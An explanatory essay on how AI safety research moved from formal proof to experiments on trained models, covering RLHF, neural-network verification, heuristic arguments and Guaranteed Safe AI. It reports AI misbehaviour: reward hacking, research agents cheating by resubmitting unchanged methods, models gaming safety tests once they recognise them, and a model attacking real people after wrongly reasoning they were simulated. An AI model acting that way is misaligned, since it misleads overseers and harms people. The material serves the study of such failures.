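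The theorems had so few users because MIRI's plan depended on developers choosing foundations designed for safety, and companies built their most capable systems on neural networks instead. Open Philanthropy's advisers had warned of this in 2016, and in May of that year MIRI added a second agenda, on machine learning. Deep learning only partly explains why MIRI turned to policy. MIRI could have studied trained models, as the growing safety teams at AI companies did, but it chose not to because its leaders were pessimistic about most of those methods too.

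Lack of time is the reason MIRI gave most consistently, in 2018, 2020 and 2024. This reason is convenient for a research institute because it leaves open the possibility that the theory was right, but MIRI's behaviour fits it well. In 2024 MIRI kept some technical research going and said that such work would probably need policy to give it more time, which suggests it did not consider the research worthless. Lack of time therefore best explains the 2024 decision and a large part of the 2020 one. This explanation is connected to deep learning, because Soares's alarm in 2018 was about the speed of progress in machine learning.

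## How experiments on trained models became the main approach

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangerous technologies, held a conference on the future of AI. Attendees helped draft a list of research priorities, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting it. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) divided the technical work on reliable AI into verification ("Did I build the system right?"), validity ("Did I build the right system?"), security and control. Verification came first in both its short-term and long-term lists.

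Russell and colleagues had some reason to be hopeful about proof, since the seL4 kernel and DARPA's hacker-resistant vehicles were recent successes. They thought engineers might verify an AI's design in the same way, by proving properties of its parts and combining the results. For the long term, they wanted research on systems that modify themselves many times, and they mentioned the obstacle that Gödel's work creates.

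They also warned that a proof about an AI could leave both a model gap and a specification gap. In their example of a bad specification, a robot vacuum cleaner that has to clean up as much dirt as possible can meet its specification perfectly by repeatedly emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. Systems that learn were even harder to verify, because the theorems then available required impractically many examples to guarantee anything useful.

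The institute's longer companion document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, expressed more doubt. It suggested that formal verification might require too many resources for the teams closest to building superintelligence when they needed it. Researchers might then do better to study which ordinary bugs were most dangerous, such as numerical overflows that appear only after long use, and to improve the software libraries that everyone in machine learning relied on.

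### Five problems for a cleaning robot

In June 2016, six researchers proposed five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which contained hardly any proof. They chose problems that they considered "ready for experimentation today" and illustrated each one with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster |
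| Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away somebody's phone because it can't ask about every object |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Use habits from the office in a factory, where they are dangerous |

These were mostly old worries in a new form, one that a graduate student with a computer could work on. The first two are specification gaps. The last is Yudkowsky's point about barrels from 2013, that success in one kind of situation is poor evidence about another. One proposed experiment was to train a speech recogniser on standard recordings and then test it on noisy or accented speech. Existing systems made many mistakes on such speech and were usually overconfident about them, so a system that could detect when its output was unreliable would be a measurable improvement.

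Amodei and colleagues praised the formal verification of the US aircraft collision-avoidance system, but wrote that formal verification is "often not feasible" for modern machine learning. They described MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own and said it had not focused much on modern systems. Four of the six (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Christiano) were also the technical advisers who assessed MIRI for Open Philanthropy that year. The critics of the old programme were therefore largely the people proposing the new one, so they were not neutral, though few others knew MIRI's arguments as well.

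The following year, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of the problems into tiny simulated worlds for testing learning programs. Two standard programs learned to collect the reward they could see but failed the tests of whether they did what their designers meant, as expected, since neither had any mechanism for doing so. But anyone could reproduce the failure and try to fix it, which gave researchers the feedback that Goertzel had in 2000 found missing from discussions of future minds.

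### Learning a goal from comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Normally a programmer writes the rule that calculates the reward. That rule is a specification and can go wrong in the same ways as other specifications. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead trained a neural network to work out the reward from people's judgements. Amodei was one of the six authors, as was Legg, who had doubted in 2008 that the Singularity Institute would finish in time.

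Their method has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. The program acts in a game or simulation and learns to increase its predicted reward, which comes from a second neural network.
2. A person watches pairs of short clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better clip in each pair.
3. The second network adjusts its predictions to fit the person's choices so far.

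The third step needs a rule that connects rewards with choices. If the network predicts a total reward of a for clip A and b for clip B, the method takes the probability that the person prefers A to be eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). With totals of 2 and 1, that is 73 per cent. If the person chooses B, training lowers the network's prediction for A relative to B. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, since people make careless mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

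| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robotics | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most games, but failure to pass the first level of Qbert |
| Backflips by a simulated robot | 900 | Consistent backflips after less than an hour of human time |

The backflip is the most interesting result because it was unclear how to write a rule that rewards a good backflip, but people can recognize one. The method was also cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost about $25.

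This was a new way to deal with the specification gap, which had troubled program verifiers since the 1970s, but it did not close the gap. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the program sometimes learned to play Pong without losing points or scoring any, so rallies became very long. The learned reward was wrong about situations that the early clips had not shown. Collecting more comparisons during training helped. Another drawback was that the specification was now a neural network, which people could not read. They can at least read a written specification, even if it is long and faulty, as De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had complained.

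### From backflips to instructions

Five years later OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that it had trained to predict the next word of text from the internet. Predicting text is not the same as following instructions, and GPT-3 often made things up or ignored what people asked for. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three stages:

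1. The contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. This used 33,000 prompts.
3. GPT-3 learned by reinforcement to produce answers that the second model scored highly, using 31,000 prompts.

Contractors preferred the answers of a small model trained in this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When the two models were the same size, contractors preferred the new one 85 per cent of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, the new models made up information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

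This was a very modest achievement by the standards of Friendly AI. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73 per cent of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues made clear that they had fitted the model to the preferences of a particular group, not to human values. The new models also usually did what the user asked, even when it was harmful.

The work also mattered to the field because it tested an alignment method on a product with real customers. Ouyang and colleagues contrasted this with earlier alignment research, which they called "rather abstract", citing theoretical work by Soares and others. The method made the product better too, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to use it, whereas no company had ever had one for adopting tiling agents.

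### The case for working on existing methods

Christiano had made the general argument in a 2016 essay about what he called prosaic AI. He thought people might build human-level AI by scaling up the kinds of system they already knew how to train, without any deep new insight into intelligence. In that case, researchers could start work on safety immediately, because they already had the basic techniques such AI would use. If new insights turned out to be necessary, what they had learned would probably still be useful. And if they found that nobody could make such systems safe, developers would have a good reason to hold back.

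MIRI had expected much the same in 2013 but looked for better foundations instead. Christiano's plan had the practical advantage of not requiring companies to abandon the systems they were already building.

Anthropic, which Amodei and other former OpenAI staff had founded, went further in a 2023 statement of its views on safety. It argued that scientists rarely make progress without close contact with what they study, that some dangers might appear only in models with nearly human abilities, and that some safety methods might work only on capable models. It concluded that safety researchers needed access to the most advanced models and that Anthropic would have to build them. This is a convenient conclusion for a company that sells advanced models, and building them adds to the competition that safety researchers worry about. The premises are still plausible, because researchers could not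 have used the Atari programs of 2017 to study how a model lies about its work.

The usual reply is that a method may work on a weak system only because the system is weak. With human feedback, for example, people can judge a backflip, but when comparing two plans by a much more capable AI, they might choose the one with the better-hidden flaw. Ouyang and colleagues called for more research on whether their results would hold as models became more capable. Yudkowsky's reply was harsher, since he thought people might not get another chance after a superintelligent AI's first serious failure.

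Anthropic's approach reduces how far ahead researchers have to predict by testing every generation of models, each only a little more capable than the last. This works if failures develop gradually and become visible before they are dangerous, but not if a model gains an important ability, such as telling a test from real use, between one generation and the next. Researchers can't use experiments on the earlier generation to determine which will happen.

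### Who did the research

Publication venues and team sizes changed along with the arguments. Yudkowsky had worked out his ideas on a mailing list, on blogs and in his institute's own reports. The 2017 paper on human preferences appeared in the proceedings of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, where any researcher in the field might read it. *Concrete Problems* and the preferences paper had six authors each, while the 2022 paper had 20 and came from an alignment team inside OpenAI.

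New money supported the work. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute gave about $7 million to 37 projects, mostly from a donation by Elon Musk, and one of the grants supported Christiano while he worked on *Concrete Problems*. Governments later funded it too. In November 2023 the British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which describes itself as the world's largest government team for AI safety and security research. It studied more than 30 advanced AI systems in its first two years. Experimental work is easier to expand with money than MIRI's mathematics was, because an institute can hire machine-learning engineers and give them models to test.

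Most people now in the field arrived after the change. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, who averaged 4.4 years' experience. A typical respondent therefore started in about 2021 or 2022, when MIRI had already given up its main project and language models were easy to experiment on. The survey recruited mainly through one conference, and 71 per cent of respondents worked at universities, so it may not represent company laboratories well.

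Sociologists call a group's shared habits of deciding what counts as knowledge its "epistemic culture". In a 2024 article, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described AI safety as a community that sustains itself through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They traced many of its ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and to longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. According to Bo and colleagues, critics including Ahmed have argued that these ties encouraged people to think alike and excluded outsiders.

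This helps to explain how the field recruited people and money, but not why it turned from proofs to experiments, because much the same community had supported both. *Concrete Problems*, for example, thanks Karnofsky and also Herreshoff, who had worked on the Löbian obstacle with Yudkowsky. The better explanation for the turn is that researchers now had models worth testing and employers who wanted the results.

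The new approach also has a narrow standard of evidence. Bo and colleagues found that technical researchers tended to place less value on studies of people, such as interviews and behavioural experiments, and worked less often with other disciplines. One interviewee complained of an "obsession with a single metric". In learning from human feedback, the field's best-established method involving people, they serve as a source of training data. A model's benchmark score for harmful answers might therefore improve without anyone finding out whether users are harmed less.

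Proof remained part of the field, but as one specialism among several. *Expert Survey* (2025), which covered research priorities in AI reliability and security, still had a category for provable safety, including both formal verification and theories of agents.

### Automated safety researchers

By 2026, AI systems were doing some of the experiments. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to look for better ways of training small language models. The aim was to reduce ten failures that researchers can already measure, including deception, making up facts, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong).

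For each failure, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, described it in a short paper, and trained the small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The overall score was a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, and this made it harder to succeed by specialising in one test. An agent that closed 90 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60 per cent. The program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

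The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues compared the methods with ideas from 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the failures. The best automated method outperformed the researchers' ideas on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

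Chen and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was not quite fair. The people had to submit an idea without testing it, while the agents could try repeatedly, and the best of about 150 noisy scores is bound to be slightly too high. The agents also sometimes cheated, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a luckier score, and Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs for this. Even so, this is a strong result for experimental safety research, because it shows that people can automate much of the work of reducing a failure once they can measure it.

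Many problems do not come with a benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps make the next one safe. Even if no AI tries to sabotage the research, the work may contain systematic errors that neither people nor AIs notice, which could leave developers confident in an unsafe system. Formal proofs have an advantage here because a proof checker can reject a faulty proof whoever wrote it. Nobody has a similar checker for the claim that a set of experiments shows a model to be safe.

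### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, threatens the experimental approach more directly. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that Chinese models went from showing almost no evaluation awareness to showing nearly as much as American models within a few months.

Anthropic examines both what its models write and what happens inside them. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) discusses its results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the automated audits, there was substantial evidence that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. As cheema points out, these figures don't measure whether this made the model's behaviour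 better or worse, or by how much.

Two other studies from November 2026 measured the effect on behaviour and got different results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong writer peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding one sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34 to 7 per cent, but cut the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, it is an example of what critics of the experimental approach had feared, since tests on the older model would have given little warning of the newer one's response.

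Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect explanations of the test's purpose moved its score substantially in opposite directions. Hsu and Arnesen think models may do badly in tests partly because they guess the purpose wrongly.

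So a test can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, and evaluators have no simple way to correct for this. Running more tests doesn't help much. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 100 real tasks but only once in 10,000 tasks that it recognises as tests. An engineer who runs 3,000 recognisable tests has a 74 per cent chance of seeing no failures. The usual calculation would give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, when the true rate in use is ten times that. A proof that covered every input would not have this weakness, because it would hold whether or not the model took an input for a test.

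Models can also be wrong about what is real. In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it believed nobody was real.

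Developers have responded by relying less on tests alone. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits that deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. Monitoring can show how a model behaves in real work, but people or other AIs must be able to understand what the model is doing. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this understanding possible are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. They also write that developers "cannot yet guarantee" that AI agents will always behave as intended.

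## What can be proved about a trained neural network

For a trained neural network, it is hard even to say what a proof covering every input should establish.

The program that runs a network is short. It multiplies and adds numbers, replaces negative results with zero or does something similar, and repeats this for each layer. It would be easier to specify and verify than a payroll program. But a proof that the program is correct would apply equally to a network that recognises cats and to one full of random numbers. The two networks differ in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a large network has billions of them.

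Nobody has a specification for the weights to meet. Hoare could define division as x = r + y × q, but no one can define a picture of a cat in terms of pixel values, and people train networks because they can't write such rules down. Researchers have therefore looked for narrower properties they can state exactly.

### Pushing a range through two neurons

Consider a network with one input, x, and two neurons. The first neuron computes max(0, 2x) and the second computes max(0, x). The output is the first value minus the second. If x is between 0 and 1, the output is 2x − x = x, so it is also between 0 and 1.

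Interval arithmetic finds limits on the output without trying each input:

1. The input is between 0 and 1.
2. So the first neuron's value is between 0 and 2, and the second's is between 0 and 1.
3. The output is at most 2 − 0 = 2 and at least 0 − 1 = −1.

This calculation covers infinitely many inputs at once and proves that the output never exceeds 2 for any of them. The limits are valid but loose, because the calculation treats the neurons as if they could have different inputs. The first neuron reaches 2 only when x is 1, and the second falls to 0 only when x is 0, so the two cannot happen together.

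The problem gets worse with depth. Suppose the output goes into a second identical pair of neurons, then a third, and so on. The true output stays between 0 and 1, but the calculated limits double with each layer, to −2 and 4 after two layers, −4 and 8 after three, and −512 and 1,024 after ten. If the specification requires the output to stay below 3, interval arithmetic can prove this for one layer but not for two.

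One remedy is to split the range. Inputs from 0 to 0.5 give limits of −0.5 and 1, and inputs from 0.5 to 1 give 0 and 1.5, so the output must be between −0.5 and 1.5. Another is to carry the formulas 2x and x forward instead of their ranges, so that the subtraction cancels. This is harder when a neuron's input could be either positive or negative, because a different formula applies in each case. The tool then has to either approximate or check both cases, and checking both for 300 such neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

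### Advice for unmanned aircraft

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast for every network. The paper's tool, also called Reluplex, considers a neuron's two cases separately only after repeated attempts to avoid doing so. Doing this for about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle the formulas for all the others.

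They tried it on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 neurons, took in five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and scored five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but could have missed a fault at an input they hadn't tried.

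Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks satisfy two properties, each ruling out "clear of conflict" advice in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. Another property took about 110 hours to prove for 41 networks, and the tool ran out of time on the other four. The tool also found an input at which one network disagreed with the table of advice it was meant to replace. Simulations had already shown a discrepancy there, and the engineers planned to retrain the network.

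One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scored advice when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. The researchers later decided that the failures were acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. They may well have been right, but De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had feared this kind of adjustment, in which people change a specification to fit the program.

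None of the properties guaranteed that the aircraft would not collide. Katz and colleagues left proving that for future work, since it would also require a model of how the aircraft move.

### The 2026 competition

These networks are now an easy test. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, each within a 116-second limit. The original times had ranged from seconds to days.

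*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that the main part of the competition had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 the year before. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines the two remedies above, formulas and splitting. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main problems, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The table shows its results on five of the sets.

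| Network | Weights | Property | Time limit per problem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The controller keeps a simulated drone stable | About 30 seconds | 68 proved, 12 refuted |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | The answer is the same throughout a region around a sentence | 20 seconds | 418 proved, 662 refuted |
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ten rules about the advice | 116 seconds | 139 proved, 47 refuted |
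| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label survives tiny changes to an image | 100 seconds | 123 proved, 77 unsolved |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to between one and all 150,528 input values | About 20 minutes | 18 proved |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove things about it. The tool settled every problem about the largest network but struggled with transformers, the kind of network behind language models, that were less than a thousandth as large. The test's designers had already cut these transformers down to two or three layers. Difficulty also depends heavily on how large an input change the property allows and on how the network was trained.

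Trusting a proof means trusting the tool that produced it, and several tools gave wrong answers, including one from the winner. ACT, a tool from Sydney, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This might be a real advance, but the designers of those problems had removed most of the cases with counterexamples, so the test was unlikely to expose a false proof, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so an answer very close to the limit can depend on which software runs the network. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

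The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave no wrong answers. Researchers at Stony Brook University had created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

### Why robustness to small changes is not safety

Many of the competition's problems concern local robustness. A network is robust at an input x, within a distance δ, if it gives the same answer for every input whose values each differ from the corresponding values in x by at most δ. For images, δ is often 1/255, which lets each colour value of a pixel change by one step of brightness.

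Robustness is a popular property to prove because the network's own answer for the original image serves as the specification, so nobody has to define a cat. But a network that answers "cat" to every image is perfectly robust, and people still need to test whether the original answers are right.

The distances are also tiny, far smaller than the difference between two ordinary photographs of the same cat. In one set of problems, a robot's camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Allowing larger changes reduces both accuracy and the share of images that can be certified. One network, trained to make verification easier, classified 83.5 per cent of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0 per cent as both correct and robust to changes of 2/255. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

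With language it isn't even clear what a small change is. The sentence problems use a language model to turn each sentence and a set of rewordings into points in a 30-dimensional space, and any point in the smallest box around them counts as a small change. The box may contain points that match no sentence, and it may leave out a rewording that nobody thought of. The proof also covers only the small classifier, not the language model that produced the points.

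Local robustness rules out sudden changes of answer between nearly identical inputs, but most of the dangers that worry AI safety researchers are not of this kind. A model that helps with a cyberattack may do so just as reliably after a small change to the request. Local robustness also doesn't solve the problem of evaluation awareness, because a real task usually differs from a test by much more than any distance these proofs cover.

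Drone stability is a better specification because it comes from the physics of flight and describes something people want. But the designers used a second small network to approximate the drone's motion, so the proof applies to that approximation and not directly to the real drone. Other researchers would leave the main network unverified and put a verified check around it.

### What understanding a network can buy

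Local robustness covers only inputs close to chosen ones. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) wanted guarantees about a network's accuracy over all its inputs. They shortened the proofs by using mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what algorithm a network's weights carry out.

Researchers trained 151 very small transformers, each with a single layer, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The specification is complete because everyone agrees what "largest" means. The networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average. The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million. But each number added to the input multiplies the work by more than 64, and four was the most the researchers could manage.

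They then worked out how the networks do the task. A transformer's attention mechanism determines how much each input item contributes to the output. In these networks, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, so in the input 5, 20, 41, 40, the 41 gets about 3.4 times as much as the 40. The network then copies the number that gets the most attention.

Because attention takes a weighted average, two different wrong numbers together cannot cause a larger error than the worse of them could alone. It is therefore enough to check inputs with at most three different values: the largest number, the last number and one other. If the network is right on all the checked inputs related to a given input, it is right on that input too.

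Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of building a proof. The table gives average results for some of them. "Steps" is the number of arithmetic operations, rounded to a power of two.

| Method | Steps | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different values | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also bound parts of the calculation separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
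| The same, with a cruder way of adding the parts | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Also approximate the part that bypasses attention | 2 million | 63.3% |
| The same, with a general-purpose error limit | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The second method needs about four million times fewer steps than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Proofs shorter than that lose much more accuracy. The fourth and sixth rows show how much understanding the network helps, since they take about as many steps as the rows above them but guarantee far less accuracy. The method in the fourth row uses the worst case for each of two parts of the calculation separately, even when no single number could produce both, which is the same mistake as using interval arithmetic on the two neurons.

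The results also suggest a way to grade explanations, because proofs gave tighter bounds for networks that fitted the researchers' description more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a method for assessing explanations from any source. Researchers have yet to learn much from using proof as a research tool in this way, as Gross and colleagues acknowledge, and these networks are far simpler than any language model.

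The main obstacle was noise, the many small irregularities in a network that appear to do nothing useful and that nobody can explain. They mostly cancel out, but a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination. When Gross and colleagues made small approximations to several of a network's components, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

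Later work has tried to attach guarantees to explanations of other networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for the automatic discovery of circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) considers a transformer with two attention heads, units that each weight the parts of the input in their own way. A standard measure suggests that one head matters less, but removing it makes the network easier to fool. Limits on the heads' behaviour over a neighbourhood of inputs show this before the head is removed. The method works on ordinary pretrained transformers, but its guarantees cover only small neighbourhoods.

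### Arguments weaker than proofs

Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC), which paid for the compact-proofs research, is looking for a way round the noise problem. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposed a formal theory of heuristic arguments. Like proofs, these would proceed step by step from the network's weights, but they would produce a best estimate instead of a guarantee.

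The main rule, given in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), is to presume that two quantities are independent unless there is an argument to the contrary. Suppose a calculation contains 10,000 small errors, each equally likely to be +0.01 or −0.01. A proof has to allow for a total error of 100. If the errors are independent, the total will typically be about 1. The presumption can be wrong, since the errors might share a cause and all have the same sign. Adding that information to the argument would change the estimate, whereas no new information can overturn a valid proof.

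Mathematicians already reason like this about statements they can't prove, but no formal system captures that reasoning. In 2022, finding a method of estimation that met all of Christiano, Neyman and Xu's requirements was still an open problem.

ARC hopes to estimate the chance of failures too rare for tests to find, and its researchers now compare their methods with random sampling. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC describes a "matching sampling principle", the conjecture that whatever people can estimate by running a network on random inputs, an algorithm can estimate at least as well from the network's structure. According to 4o4 AI's *Competing with sampling*, a summary of an ARC post, the explanations that the algorithm uses may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. ARC thus no longer requires explanations that people can understand, whereas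 De Millo, Lipton and Perlis wanted human readers, as most interpretability researchers still do.

In May 2026 ARC reached its goal for one simple class of networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a method for basic networks with very wide layers and random weights. The method needs no samples and is substantially more efficient than sampling, both in theory and in experiments. But these networks are untrained, so they have no learned behaviour to explain. 4o4 AI reports progress on trained networks, but only ones with two layers.

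Critics have doubted that the method will extend to useful models. If a network fails once in a million uses, an estimate with an error of one in a thousand is too imprecise to measure the failure rate. A network may also be right because of facts about the world, such as that apples fall, which nobody could work out from its weights alone. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* replies that the same sort of objection would seem to rule out training itself. A network has too few weights to memorise every fact about falling fruit, but training still finds the general pattern. This is a reason to keep trying, though it doesn't show that anyone can find the explanations.

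Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* estimates that one to ten people work on this agenda full time. In *Returning to ARC*, the centre's returning executive director calls it "an ambitious bet" and expects ARC to grow rapidly.

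## Guaranteed Safe AI and the British Safeguarded AI programme

Nobody can yet prove much about the weights of a large network. Starting in 2023, several well-known researchers proposed leaving the network unverified and having it output a proof that each of its actions is safe. A small, trusted program would check each proof and block any action without a valid one.

### Proof against a hostile AI

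The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued for proof a decade earlier, in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013). He proposed starting with modest limits. Engineers would prove that an early AI ran only on specified hardware, used only specified resources, shut down when it should, and improved itself only in ways that preserved these limits. Such proofs concern what an AI can do, whereas Yudkowsky had hoped for proofs about its goals. Omohundro thought an AI should also want to obey its limits, because otherwise it would look for ways around them.

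Omohundro wrote that "theorems are only as good as the models they are based on" and that a hostile AI would try to reach situations that the model described wrongly. Cryptographers already had this problem. Researchers had shown that one virtual machine (a simulated computer) could steal a secret key from another, supposedly separate one on the same hardware by watching a part of the processor that both used. Omohundro also accepted that engineers can constrain physical systems only probabilistically, since a cosmic ray might flip a bit.

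In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) called proof "the only path to controllable AGI". They wanted AI to discover useful algorithms and then rewrite them as ordinary code that carries a proof that it meets its specifications. Special hardware would not run powerful software without such a proof. DNA synthesisers, drones and chip factories would have similar checks. People would keep control of the specifications, and no AI would be allowed to write the proof checker.

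Their argument that no other path would work relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every situation the axioms allow has a proof from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so Tegmark and Omohundro inferred that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it. This inference holds for a completely described computer, whose states someone could in principle check one by one. It doesn't hold for a system that includes the outside world, where a proof may be missing only because the axioms are incomplete. If the axioms for McCarthy's airport leave out whether pilots obey instructions, nobody can prove that the landings are safe, even if the pilots do obey.

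### World model, specification and verifier

In May 2024, 17 researchers turned these ideas into a general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024). They included Tegmark, Omohundro, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and Clark Barrett, who had helped create Reluplex. The paper came about partly because Bengio, Tegmark, Stuart Russell and David Dalrymple had met at the British government's AI summit at Bletchley and noticed how similar their plans were.

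Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as having three parts besides the AI. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows, with a proof or a limit on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives some of the levels.

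| Part | Near the bottom | In the middle | At or near the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a learned simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| Specification (0–7) | 1: people's intuitive judgements | 3: handwritten rules for a few limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
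| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 5: an automatic search for failures that also looks inside the AI | 9: a proved limit on the probability of failure |

Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read and understand, a requirement De Millo, Lipton and Perlis would have liked. But Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, since people need to understand only the checker.

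The framework covers a wide range of projects. A full proof of good behaviour would need a specification at level 7, while a level 3 specification might concern a single machine. The framework is hard to criticise as a whole because an objection to one level may not apply to another.

### A battery on an island

Dalrymple and colleagues list power grids among the systems their approach could help secure. Suppose an AI controls a large battery on a small island, charging it when electricity is cheap and selling the power later. The grid's frequency should stay near 50 hertz. It falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand.

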